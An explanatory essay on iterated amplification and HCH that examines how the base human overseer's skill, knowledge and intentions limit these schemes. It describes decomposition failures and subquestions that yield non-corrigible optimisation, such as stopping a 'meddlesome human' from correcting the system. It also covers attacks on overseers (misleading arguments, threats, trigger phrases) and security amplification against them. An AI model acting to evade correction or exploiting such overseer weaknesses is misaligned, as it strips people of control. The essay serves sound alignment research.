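# How the competence of the base human limits iterated amplification and HCH

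## What the base human does in amplification and HCH

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems to do work that no single person can do or even judge. A person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, a new assistant learns to reproduce those answers, and the person then uses it to take on harder questions. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised version in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed both ideas in the 2010s. Both rely on one person's judgement at every step. The base overseer is that person or a model standing in for them.

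*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But one person can't judge how well an AI system runs economic policy or manages the security of a large computer network, because there is too much to take in. Waiting for results is slow (ten years for a new transit system, by the paper's estimate). People usually fall back on a proxy they can measure, such as user satisfaction, but a system that optimises hard for satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate users. The paper instead proposes leaving the judging to a person and giving that person help.

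### HCH and a small tree

Paul Christiano (2018) defines HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in January 2016. Suppose a human, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The Hugh whom the machine imitates can then consult an imitated Hugh, who can do the same. Christiano offered this as the best way then available to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment".

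An invented everyday case makes it less dizzying. A neighbour asks Hugh whether to repair an old car with a failing gearbox or to replace it with a newer used one. Hugh doesn't know offhand, so Hugh splits the question, and two of the copies split their parts again:

```
Repair the old car, or replace it?
|-- What will the old car cost over three years?
|   |-- What does the gearbox repair cost?            1,400
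|   `-- What else will probably fail by then?         1,200
`-- What will a newer used car cost over three years?
    |-- What is the purchase price?                   8,000
    |-- What will the old car sell for as it stands?  1,500
    `-- What repairs will the newer car need?           600
```

The whole structure is called the tree, each place where one copy answers one question is a node, and splitting a question into smaller ones is decomposition. The copy on the first branch reports 2,600. The copy on the second reports 7,100 (8,000 minus 1,500 plus 600), and Hugh, at the top, tells the neighbour to repair.

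That answer may well be wrong. If the newer car will still be worth 5,000 after three years and the old one nothing, then replacing costs 2,100 and is the cheaper choice. All the arithmetic in the tree was correct, but the copy on the second branch didn't think of resale value. A hundred more copies below that node would help only if Hugh had the habit of asking one of them what the comparison leaves out, and that copy, who is also Hugh, would have to think of the answer.

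Whether the process ends also depends on how Hugh handles questions. When one reader of the post, Richard_Kennaway, asked how the recursion could ever bottom out, another, Vaniver, replied that some strategies do fail. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. A strategy that can work is for Hugh to answer the questions he can, split those that are too complicated, and say so honestly when he can do neither. Christiano conceded a related point to a third reader, cousin_it: if the chain of questions never ends, more than one process fits the definition, and some of them could be bad. cousin_it's example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano would not count on a training method to avoid such processes by luck.

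The tree above is an example of weak HCH, in which each copy answers one question and then takes no further part. Strong HCH allows longer exchanges. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research non-profit that studied how people can divide up thinking, explains how this works using references to copies. When Hugh puts a question to a copy, Hugh gets back the reply and a reference to that copy as it stood after replying. Hugh can later use the reference to send that copy a follow-up, or pass it to a different copy, who can then ask questions too. In the car example, Hugh could ask whether the 1,200 includes new tyres, whereas in weak HCH Hugh would have to start afresh with a copy who knows nothing of the earlier estimate. References can also stand for data. Ought's example is sorting a list of a million items, which is too long to read out to the first copy.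 With references, each copy opens only the parts it needs. Christiano came to mean strong HCH when writing "HCH" without a qualifier, but many readers still pictured the weak version, which accounts for some of the confusion about how much HCH could do.

### One round of amplification

Nobody can consult perfect copies of Hugh, so a practical scheme has to train something to play their part. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) illustrates one round with the job of a personal assistant. A person, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do the job as H would. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can use many copies at once. One copy works out when the client's team should meet while another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. Building this larger system, which Cotra writes as Amplify(H, A[0]), is the amplification step. The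 system is slow and takes a lot of resources to run, but it makes better decisions than A[0] does alone. In the distillation step, a new model, A[1], learns to reproduce the system's results quickly. The next round starts with H and copies of A[1].

H remains the same person in every round of Cotra's formula, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)). Some readers of Cotra's post doubted this, and one proposed rewriting the procedure so that the amplified system replaces H after the first round. As the assistants improve, H improves only by having better assistants to ask.

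Christiano and colleagues start with a weaker model than Cotra does. Their model X initially answers at random, so H gets no useful help from it, and X first learns from H's unaided answers. Once X can reproduce those, H can break slightly harder questions into subquestions X can answer, and X learns the resulting answers. To save H's time, they also train a second model to imitate H's decisions (which subquestion to ask, how to combine the answers), and that model then produces most of the training examples.

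They tried this on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in the place of H. In one of them the context is a permutation σ, a fixed reshuffling of 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after k reshuffles, for any k below 64. The program can look up the effect of a single reshuffle, and it applies the rule

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

with one extra reshuffle when the number is odd. Without help it can do two or three reshuffles. When X has learned those, the program can use X to get four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and two further doublings of this kind cover everything up to 63. Training took about 7,000 calls to the program. Ordinary supervised learning on the toy problems, from finished answers, took tens of millions of examples. So the loop can be stable and cheap when the base overseer has a rule that works. The rule in this case provably reaches every k, though, and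 Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments shed no light on whether people can find comparable rules for messy real-world tasks.

### Why HCH is the limit

If each distillation step were perfect, the model would answer as H alone would after the first round, and as H would with copies of H to consult after the second. Each round would add a level to the tree. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a human answering questions with access to a model M, and notes that training M to imitate Amp(M) moves M towards the point where the two are the same. At that point M answers every question as the human would with access to M, which is Christiano's definition of the machine that Hugh consults. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model size and training time.

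Real training stops well short of HCH, and the trained model may not work like a tree internally. Christiano and colleagues split questions into subquestions only to generate training examples, and they expect the model to find its own, perhaps more holistic, way to the same answers. HCH is therefore better understood as the target of training. If a tree of perfect copies of a person could never answer a question, perfect imitation training with that person wouldn't produce the answer either.

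Christiano also defined versions that someone could build. In one, an algorithm predicts what the human would say after consulting the same algorithm. In another, which Christiano named max-HCH, a reinforcement learner searches for the output the human will rate most highly after consulting the learner. The human in max-HCH only has to judge answers, which is often easier than writing them, but the human's judgement still determines which output is chosen. No version can be more capable than its predictor or learner, so both the base human and the machine learning limit what it can do.

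### What the person supplies

The base human's ability, knowledge and intentions are distinct. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) draws this distinction for AI assistants, calling an assistant aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the person prefers them to oranges is still aligned. More knowledge or ability would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

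The same division applies to Hugh. Ability covers splitting the question, combining the answers, and noticing that resale value is missing. Knowledge covers facts such as the price of a gearbox. It is probably the easiest of the three to supply from outside, since Ought sees no great difficulty in letting every copy query a search engine or an encyclopaedia, but this wouldn't reveal the missing question. Intentions determine whether each copy is trying to help the neighbour or, for example, to send business to a cousin's garage.

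The base human's intentions matter beyond honesty, because nothing outside the tree grades its answers. In the transit example of Christiano and colleagues, the question of which of two designs is better breaks down into usefulness, cost and risk, and each of those breaks down further. Whoever combines the pieces has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh present costs against future ones. The model learns these value judgements along with the skill, and only the way the base overseer combines the parts defines a good answer.

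### Capable, and still corrigible

Two separate questions about any such tree are what it can do and whether it stays corrigible. Corrigible here means that it keeps trying to help the user and to keep the user informed and in control. This is the broad sense used in Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), which includes helping people find and fix their own mistakes in building the AI. Others often use the word more narrowly. The 2026 paper *Corrigibility Transformation*, for instance, uses it only for goals that allow changes requested through designated channels.

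Christiano gives a reason to expect corrigibility to survive repeated amplification. A system with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would want that idea improved. Drifts in values then tend to get corrected, unless one is large enough to destroy the corrigibility itself. The argument is informal, as Christiano acknowledged, but it requires only modest ability from the base human, since noticing that someone is being misled should be much easier than devising the deception.

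Christiano wrote that the more guarded Hugh is, the less capable the system, and the more likely it is to reflect Hugh's interests. If Hugh refuses to engage with any unfamiliar argument, the tree is safe but not very useful. Hubinger also treats alignment and competitiveness as separate questions. Whether HCH is aligned depends heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow. Whether it can compete with other AI systems depends on whether those humans can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. They needn't be ordinary untrained people, but they must be the sort from whom developers would really collect training data. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) makes a similar split, treating the hope for AI systems that do only what their supervisors would want as one foundation of Christiano's programme and the amplification algorithms as another.

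### A better person, or more of the same one

Improving the base overseer differs from other improvements to the tree. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, suggested treating HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human h and the time t that each copy gets to think, not counting time spent waiting for replies. Practical versions also need a limit on the number of copies. In the car example, more copies would let Hugh get estimates for more makes of car, and more time would let each copy read the service history properly. Better assistants would answer in one step what used to take a whole branch, though they would have learned to do so from trees with Hugh as the base human. Putting a mechanic in Hugh's place changes every node, including the ones where someone decides what to ask.

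Christiano and cousin_it disagreed about how much the other improvements can make up for the person's limits. cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a tree with ten levels could solve if each copy had one day and ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which adds up to some three million years of one person's thinking, though no copy thinks for more than a day. Christiano's answer began "Depends on the human". He then guessed that the tree was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with references allowed, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

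In Ought's notation, f(x, n) is the answer to question x from a tree that makes at most n calls to a given person, with a fixed time per call. For each person, there is a set of questions that the tree answers correctly for some finite n. A more capable person might enlarge that set, or might only reduce the number of calls and the rate of errors. Cotra lists the second possibility among the conditions that amplification seems to need. The condition is that anyone above some threshold of general ability can eventually solve whatever an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given enough time, memory and similarly able assistants (a property known as universality), and that at least some human experts are above the threshold. If there is no such threshold, or if the people who would do the work fall below it, some questions stay out of reach however large the tree grows.

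## Breaking questions into parts, and the skill it takes

Leaving out resale value in the car example was a mistake in decomposition, which is most of what the base overseer does at any node. Hugh has to pick subquestions whose answers would settle the question, and word each one for a copy of himself who knows nothing else about the case. He then has to judge how far to trust the answers and what they imply together. He also has to know when to stop splitting the question and just answer it.

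Ought points out in its taxonomy that an error by the copy at the top spoils the final answer, and that an error lower down can spoil it too if the copies above aren't careful. A copy can take on less responsibility by doing very little itself and delegating the rest, but then it has to delegate well and tell the copy above how reliable the result is.

### Taking turns, splitting, and pointing

Ought's taxonomy starts with the simplest way of using a person, H, and builds on it. Each call to H lasts fifteen minutes. With a single call, the answer f(x, n) is H(x), which is limited to what H can do in that time.

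Iteration puts the calls in sequence. With three of them,

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The formula reads from the inside out. The first person sees the task, the number of calls still to come (2) and a placeholder, "init", where a partial answer would go, and leaves notes. The next person sees the task, the number 1 and the notes, and improves on them. The last person sees a 0 and has to finish. Total thinking time can now be very long, but progress can only be passed on through notes that one person can write and the next can read within their fifteen minutes.

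Writing such notes is a skill of its own. In an experiment called Relay, Ought (2018) had volunteers take ten-minute turns at mathematical programming puzzles. Most needed several attempts to learn to work this way, because the group does better when each person makes a small contribution and improves the next person's starting point than when each tries to get as far as possible alone. It seemed to help if people spent part of their turn restating the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for the subproblems, and marked which tasks were ready to start and which were still too vague. The volunteers also varied a lot in puzzle-solving ability, and some could not have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited turns, so Ought found it hard to tell whether a failure came from dividing the work or from the volunteers' ability.

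Recursion lets H call further copies of H while working on a task, which Ought writes as f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n). Without the limit this is HCH. Ought's example is 351 × 5019, and one way to do it is:

```
What is 351 × 5019?                        1,761,669
|-- What is 300 × 5019?                    1,505,700
|-- What is 51 × 5019?                       255,969
`-- What is 1,505,700 + 255,969?           1,761,669
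```

The limit n works as a budget. Each copy decides how much of its budget a subquestion may use and gets back whatever is left, so it has to guess in advance which part of the problem is hard.

In theory the answers to subquestions arrive instantly, but with real people somebody has to wait for them. Ought's preferred solution is to have a different worker pick up the task when the answers arrive. That worker has only what the first worker wrote down, without the rest of the thinking that led to the subquestions.

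Pointers, the references to data described in the previous section, let a copy ask about something without spelling it out. If Hugh marks the two numbers in "What is 300 × 5019?" as separate objects, the next copy sees only "What is #1 × #2?" and can open either number or pass it on unopened. Ought notes that recursion or iteration with pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works in small steps on a long tape, and each copy can perform one step while seeing only the current spot on the tape. Copies of a person who can follow a short table of rules can therefore run any program. But nobody has a program for choosing between two transit designs, so the person still has to come up with the steps.

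### Meta-execution

Christiano's meta-execution combines recursion and pointers and adds one more layer. A group of copies works out what a single copy should do with its input, whereas normally that copy would read the input and decide for itself. No member of the group has to read all of the input.

The basic object is a message, a piece of text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents, which are copies of the base overseer as it stood at some moment. Because messages can point to messages, a tree of short ones can represent an object of any size. When an input arrives, the system wraps it in a message of the form "what should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" and shows that to a fresh copy of the overseer. At first, the copy sees only that line, with both pointers unopened.

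From there the copy makes one move at a time. It can open a pointer and read its contents, start a new copy, send a message to a copy and see the reply, or reply to whoever asked, which ends its work. Christiano's *alba*, a code version of the scheme that a person can try by typing in the moves, adds a command that gives a copy a pointer to itself. Hugh can put that pointer in a message so that others can ask him what he meant.

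The top copy replies with a message, which the system has to turn into an action. It does this by asking more questions, such as what text the agent should output, what the first character of that text is, and what is left after removing it. These can be broken down until each has a yes or no answer. A budget, say a billion operations, keeps the process finite. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy that asks a question gives part of its budget to the copy that answers. A copy that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to explain that it needs more.

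Nothing in the scheme changes once it exists. If Hugh asks for a sorted version of the list in #1, he gets a pointer to a new list, and #1 stays as it was. Similarly, when copy @7 replies, Hugh also gets a reference to a new copy, @8. He can still go back to @7, who will remember nothing about the exchange.

Christiano's reason for this is that it reduces what the base overseer must know. If nodes could overwrite shared data, each would need to know who else was using it and what they expected to find there. Conventions about this differ from program to program, so the base overseer would need to know the right ones from the start. When the data can't change, a node still needs judgement, but only about which reply would help the copy that asked.

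### A worked example

Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line test bed for HCH, controls exactly what a person sees at each point. The person sees the question, a scratchpad and any subquestions asked so far. Answers to the subquestions appear as closed pointers, which the person can open or pass along unread. The person can also ask subquestions, rewrite the scratchpad and reply to the question.

Suppose the neighbour wants to know how much the old car's repairs have cost so far, and hands over a service record with two entries. This invented example follows Patchwork's rule about closed answers but omits the scratchpad. Pointer numbering restarts in every node, so #1 in one row is a different object from #1 in another.

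| Node | Question it receives | What the copy does | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How much has the owner spent on the repairs in #1? | Opens #1: "a record with first entry #2 and remaining entries #3". Asks B "What did the repair in #2 cost?" Asks C "How much has the owner spent on the repairs in #3?" Asks E to add the two closed answers. | E's answer, unopened |
| B | What did the repair in #1 cost? | Opens #1: "March, new exhaust, 300" | 300 |
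| C | How much has the owner spent on the repairs in #1? | Opens #1: "a record whose only entry is #2". Asks D "What did the repair in #2 cost?" | D's answer, unopened |
| D | What did the repair in #1 cost? | Opens #1: "June, gearbox seal, 450, warranty job" | 450 |
| E | What is #1 plus #2? | Opens both: 300 and 450 | 750 |

The five copies use ten operations in total, and A, who is responsible for the answer, never sees a sum of money. The same method would work for a record with two thousand entries. In full meta-execution, another tree would produce each row by working out what a copy with that view should do next.

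The answer is wrong, because the warranty paid for the gearbox seal and the owner has spent only 300. B, D and E all answered their questions correctly. The mistake is in the wording of the questions A and C passed on. Each was asked what the owner *spent* but passed on a question about what the repair *cost*, and both did this because both are Hugh. D could see the word "warranty" but had no reason to think it mattered. Even if D had replied "450, but under warranty", C and A would have passed that along unopened, and E, who knows only that there are two things to add, would have had to guess what to do with it.

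No single copy did anything that would look like a mistake given what that copy could see. The same tree would have got the answer right if Hugh had been in the habit of asking "What did the owner pay for the repair in #2?" He could also open the answers and check them, which takes more operations and more reading.

Ought worries about failures of this sort, in which every copy acts sensibly on what it sees but none sees the whole. One remedy in the taxonomy is to keep questions open after they are answered, so that later copies can improve the answers and pass any change on to the nodes that used the old version. Another is to give a copy a pointer to the entire tree and let it ask other copies to look for problems. But copies would also have to decompose the problem of examining a huge computation a small piece at a time. Ought acknowledges that the tree might already need to be good at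 this kind of reasoning before it could use it to repair its own reasoning.

### The 2018 experiments

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the program that stood in for Hugh had a rule for splitting questions in each of the five toy tasks, including the permutation task described earlier.

| Task | Question | The program's rule | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k reshuffles? | Do half the reshuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
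| Expression evaluation | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find the values of y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask again from there | 20,000 |
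| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

The last two rules are simplified here, and the full rule for shortest paths shows how much know-how went into the program. To find the distance from x to y, the program first checks whether x links directly to y, and if so answers 1. Otherwise it queries the model for the first point on the way, z, and checks that x links to z. If there is no link, it returns a question mark. If there is, it queries the model for the distance from z to y and adds one. To find z, the program collects two candidates, one from the model and the other either from the model again or at random from the points next to x. If both candidates are next to x, it keeps the one closer to y. If only one is, it keeps that one, and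 if neither is, it picks a random point next to x.

Whoever wrote those lines had already decided when to stop, which answers to check, and what to do when an answer makes no sense. The program also got simple facts about the network, such as whether x links to y, straight from the data, and these were always correct.

Christiano and colleagues compared their amplification-trained model with supervised learning from correct answers. Their model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice the computation per question. They count this as a success because amplification is meant for cases where nobody has correct answers to train on. Training started with problems of size 8, and the size increased towards 64 each time the model got at least 85% of its training answers right. Running the rules directly as a recursive program, with no learning, would have been inefficient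 for every task.

All of these results take the decomposition as given. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei left human feedback to later versions.

The 2018 paper argues that people should be able to break tasks into parts, because doing so with a capable assistant must be easier than doing the whole task alone. It adds that the split can be inefficient, since the model can still learn if ten assistants together do 10% better than one. The assistants also don't have to work at the same time, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. Human organisations face all of these problems and still often outperform individuals.

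That is a reasonable case for thinking that people can split many tasks usefully, but a weaker one for thinking that they will notice when they haven't. Christiano and colleagues could check the answers in their toy tasks, but nobody can in the intended use. So if Hugh splits a question in a way that makes the answer worse, the model learns the worse answer just as readily.

The system's designers also have to do some decomposition, because the model must train on every kind of subquestion the base overseer will ask, as well as on the questions people care about. In the toy tasks, the original mix of questions already covered the subquestions. For realistic tasks, Christiano and colleagues leave the designer to work out a suitable mix.

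### Questions that are unsafe to ask

The choice of subquestions can affect whether the system is corrigible, as well as whether its answer is right. Christiano gave an example in which a copy has to decide what to do for a user. The copy asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" and acts on the answer. Each step looks innocent, but Christiano argued that together they produce a system that isn't corrigible. The copies answering the second question look for whatever scores best on an estimate of the user's values, and the question doesn't require them to leave the user able to correct that estimate.

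Some readers had trouble seeing what was wrong with this pair of questions. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a post by the independent researcher Wei Dai (2018), William Saunders, a University of Toronto student who later worked with Ought, wondered whether the trouble came from a mismatch between the two steps. If the copies in the later step understood the user better than the copies who wrote the description, they might realise that the user would object to the description, and hide what they were doing. If so, the pair of questions would be fine as long as both steps used equally good models of the user, or the search for the best behaviour was mild.

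Christiano disagreed, saying that however good the model and however mild the search, it was "just not a good question to be asking". Dai then asked what a copy should do instead, and Christiano admitted to having been sloppy. The two questions are a fine way to predict which action the user would judge best, but a bad way to decide what to do. For that, Christiano recommended asking what one should do given that this description is one's best guess at the user's values. Treating the description as a guess rather than as the goal gives a copy a reason to find out more before acting.

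Dai had assumed that the description would include its own uncertainty, since leaving that out seemed too obvious a mistake, and so had thought the example was making a subtler point. Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough. The copies also have to remember that the values are *the user's*, and they have to recognise a bad step in their reasoning, such as making sure that a meddlesome human can't stop them. Even for a task like making toast, according to Christiano, "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" is a question to avoid. It is better to ask for the fastest way to do it corrigibly, or for the pros and cons of each method along with the method.

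An honest and helpful person would ask the first toast question without hesitation. Christiano therefore thinks the base overseer needs more than good intentions and common sense, and must also understand which kinds of optimisation lead to trouble. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage it today, but his main reason for optimism was the hope that researchers would come to understand the problem better. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to stay corrigible. An overseer who asks only careful questions probably also needs a larger tree to reach the same performance.

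Dai found it odd to call the trained AI unaligned and the person aligned when the person, given enough time or enough copies, would make the same mistake. Christiano answered that a large organisation of aligned people can be unaligned too. That seems right, and it means that anyone choosing a base overseer has to look at the questions the person would ask as well as their motives.

### Who holds the skill

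So far Hugh has been described as a single person who brings all of this to the job. Saunders argued that this picture misleads people about why HCH might be safe, and compared it with two others.

In the familiar picture, Bob, a worker from Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs), receives a question in ordinary language, thinks about it briefly, and sends subquestions to other workers. He brings whatever skill he happens to have. This is supposed to be safe because Bob means well and thinks like a human, and because other people can read the messages. Saunders found this argument incomplete because it doesn't rule out a tree of Bobs handing control, deliberately or accidentally, to an unsafe process like the toast-making one.

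Another version has no Bob, and the "human" in HCH is a lookup table. Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers who build the table by writing down 100 million possible questions and, for each one, the subquestions to ask and some simple code for combining the answers. All the skill comes from Alice's team, who used it before the system ran.

In Saunders's remaining picture, Bob returns, now following instructions from Alice's team. The team has worked out how to split questions safely and tested its methods on people like Bob. Bob studies the resulting instructions and applies them while the team checks his work. He replaces a table too large to write out, much as a trained translator replaces a list of every possible ten-word English sentence with its German translation. Most of the skill is still Alice's, but Bob adds some common sense. For example, he can tell what a question with a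 typo was meant to say, even though the table has no entry for it.

One reader objected that the table, and the manual to the extent that Bob just follows it, would again require researchers to spot and solve every important problem of reasoning before anyone built the system. Avoiding that requirement had attracted people to Christiano's approach. Saunders partly agreed, saying that Alice's team could add misspelt versions of every question and a thousand sanity checks to the table, but would still need a process that could correct any way the reasoning might go wrong. How much Bob could catch would also depend on how much each copy of him is allowed to see.

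When people understand a subject completely, a very small table of stored moves can be enough. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used another of its prototypes, which stores a person's moves and replays them whenever the same view recurs. Elkins answered questions about the value of two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. The stored moves could then evaluate every other expression in the language with no further human input, including some whose evaluation never ends. Pointers made much of this possible, because a move that Elkins made without looking at the details applied whatever the details were. But evaluating lambda expressions takes only a handful of rules, and Elkins knew them all beforehand.

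For ordinary questions, Ought's volunteers had begun something closer to Alice's manual, collecting strategies and norms in a shared document while they worked together on school reading-comprehension tests. They had to settle, for example, whether a person who can't make good use of the remaining time budget should hand it back or use it up. Ought concluded that it needed a mostly stable group who could build up expertise in decomposition over many sessions. At the end of 2018, the group still didn't consistently agree on the norms or follow them.

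## How much each copy may see: high- and low-bandwidth overseers

A few stored moves were enough for Elkins because each one responded to a very small view. The size of the view matters more for ordinary questions, since a person who sees a whole problem can apply far more knowledge to it than one who sees three words of it. Saunders noticed that discussions of Christiano's scheme mixed up two different kinds of overseer, and called them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth.

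A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to handle an input. They may read as much of it as time allows, delegate parts of the work, and read the results. The main requirement is that they are trying to help. Hugh in the car example is this kind of overseer. Saunders's main doubt is whether Hugh can divide up the work well enough. For instance, could someone solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't know the subject and who also get only 15 minutes each with the book?

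A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a set small enough for the developers to test. This limit applies to both the original question and the answers from other copies. The overseer receives anything larger as a pointer with its contents hidden.

A lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth person. Since the set of inputs is finite, developers could show the person every input and record each response. If the person's responses to an input vary, the developers could show it several times and record how often each response comes up. With 100 million inputs at 30 seconds each, this would take about 830,000 hours, or some 400 years of one person's full-time work, which is large but not absurd. Alice's table in the previous section is an overseer of this kind. Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that a lookup table, consulted enough times, could do a certain task should also doubt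 that a low-bandwidth person could do it.

### Why anyone would restrict the view

The reason is security. Christiano uses "attack" for a sequence of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating with the person on the other end, such as a clever but misleading argument, a threat, or strange text that exploits a quirk of the reader's mind. Asking more copies can help against random lapses, but an argument that would persuade Hugh to sabotage the work would persuade every copy of Hugh that reads it. A corrupted copy can also pass the argument on to others. Saunders took Christiano to believe that a high-bandwidth tree would probably go wrong in this way after some number of rounds.

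Security amplification is Christiano's name for combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. His argument that this is possible needs a measure of how complex a query is, where a query is anything one can ask over a text channel.

1. A group answers a complex query by splitting it into less complex ones, and keeps splitting until it reaches queries that are too simple to split. Call the complexity of these foundational queries k₀.
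2. Call the complexity of the simplest attack on a single person k_A. The hope is that k_A is greater than k₀, so that every query that can't be split is safe for a person to read.
3. If someone sends the group a query of complexity k_A or more, the group splits it into pieces that are all below k_A, and those pieces are safe.
4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A group made up of such groups is harder still to attack, and after enough rounds nobody could feasibly find an attack.

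To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking a person to make up queries at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. The person might type random characters, or ask about something that happened to them, or keep dividing the space of possible questions and tossing a coin to choose a part. Half of the time, though, the person makes up a query, works out what subqueries would come up in answering it, and picks one of those. If µ(Q) is the probability that this procedure produces the query Q, then the complexity of Q is

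k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20. By this measure, a long question that people often ask can be simpler than a short run of random letters.

### When a subquery is simpler than its parent

Splitting only helps if the pieces really are simpler than the whole. Suppose a query Q leads to N subqueries, and Q′ is one of them. The procedure can arrive at Q′ by choosing the subquery method (probability 1/2), making up Q (probability µ(Q)) and then picking Q′ from the N subqueries (probability 1/N). Other parent queries could also lead to Q′, and their contributions add up:

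µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the possible parents. Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this as long as Q accounts for less than 1/2N of the total probability of all the parents.

With N = 16 subqueries per parent, 1/(2N) is 1/32, so someone who sees only a subquery must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquery must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

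Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", which might come up while someone is working out whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. In the car example, "What does a gearbox repair cost?" could come from deciding whether to repair a car, checking a garage's quote, or haggling over a used car. "What does a gearbox repair cost for my neighbour, who commutes 40 miles and wants to sell in spring?" has very few possible parents. A question with 1,024 equally likely parents is at least 5 bits simpler than any of them. With 32, the inequality guarantees only that the question is no more complex than its parents, and with just one, it could be up to 5 bits more complex.

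This requirement makes good decomposition harder. More context in the questions would have prevented the wrong total in the service-record tree, but it would also have made the parent question easier to guess. A base overseer therefore needs to know which few words of context are useful enough to justify the extra bits.

Christiano thought the real situation was better than the inequality suggests. The queries that arrive are usually drawn from a range of possibilities, so the number of parents is effectively larger, and a person making up random queries might also think of a simple one directly. But he was certain this definition of complexity was not the right one. He thought a proper analysis would probably need the network of questions and subquestions to be well mixed, with no small cluster of questions that mostly lead back to one another. The argument also requires corrigible copies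 to be corrigible as a group, and the two questions about a user's values in the previous section show how that can fail.

### What the splitting might protect against

Christiano imagines a person who fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, the top copy sees only something like "the sentence with list of words #1". Other copies each read one word, and still others combine their reports into a description such as "the claim that #1 does not have property #2", so no copy reads the whole phrase. To trigger the failure, an attacker would have to set up a situation in which the copies themselves come up with those words, and the copies can make this harder by randomly varying their wording.

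Bad arguments that people find convincing are a harder case, because someone has to judge whether each step is valid. Christiano suggested that copies could judge more abstractly, by asking whether conclusion #1 follows from premises #2 and #3, and could then review how they reached their verdict. An argument could still seem convincing at every level of review. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example that was also plainly wrong, and he wasn't sure that "unreasonably convincing" would be the right description of it.

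Christiano first published this approach to security in 2016. In a note added later, he wrote that he still found the basic idea plausible but that meta-execution alone clearly couldn't work.

### How many queries can anyone test?

The argument also depends on simple queries being safe for the person at the base. Christiano had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had learned about every danger anyone could think of, and he proposed testing such a person directly. Ten testers who each produce one query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about two million a year. He guessed that testers trying to find attacks would find them between 10 and 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Their two million queries would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random ones, so checking whether 100 million random queries contain an attack looks easy.

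Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. He said he would be surprised if a search of 10⁸ queries found an attack against a careful overseer, and thought developers could probably strengthen the overseer if it did. These are one person's guesses about an unusually well-prepared human. Testing couldn't settle the matter for 10³⁰ queries, because ten testers would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover them, even with the most favourable multiplier.

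Saunders treated the two figures as sizes for the set of inputs that a low-bandwidth overseer may see. That is a fair reading, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and so no more than 10⁸ different queries can each have a probability of at least 1 in 10⁸. In bits, 10⁸ possibilities come to about 27 and 10³⁰ to about 100. Saunders worked out what would fit:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities (27 bits) | 10³⁰ possibilities (100 bits) |
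|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

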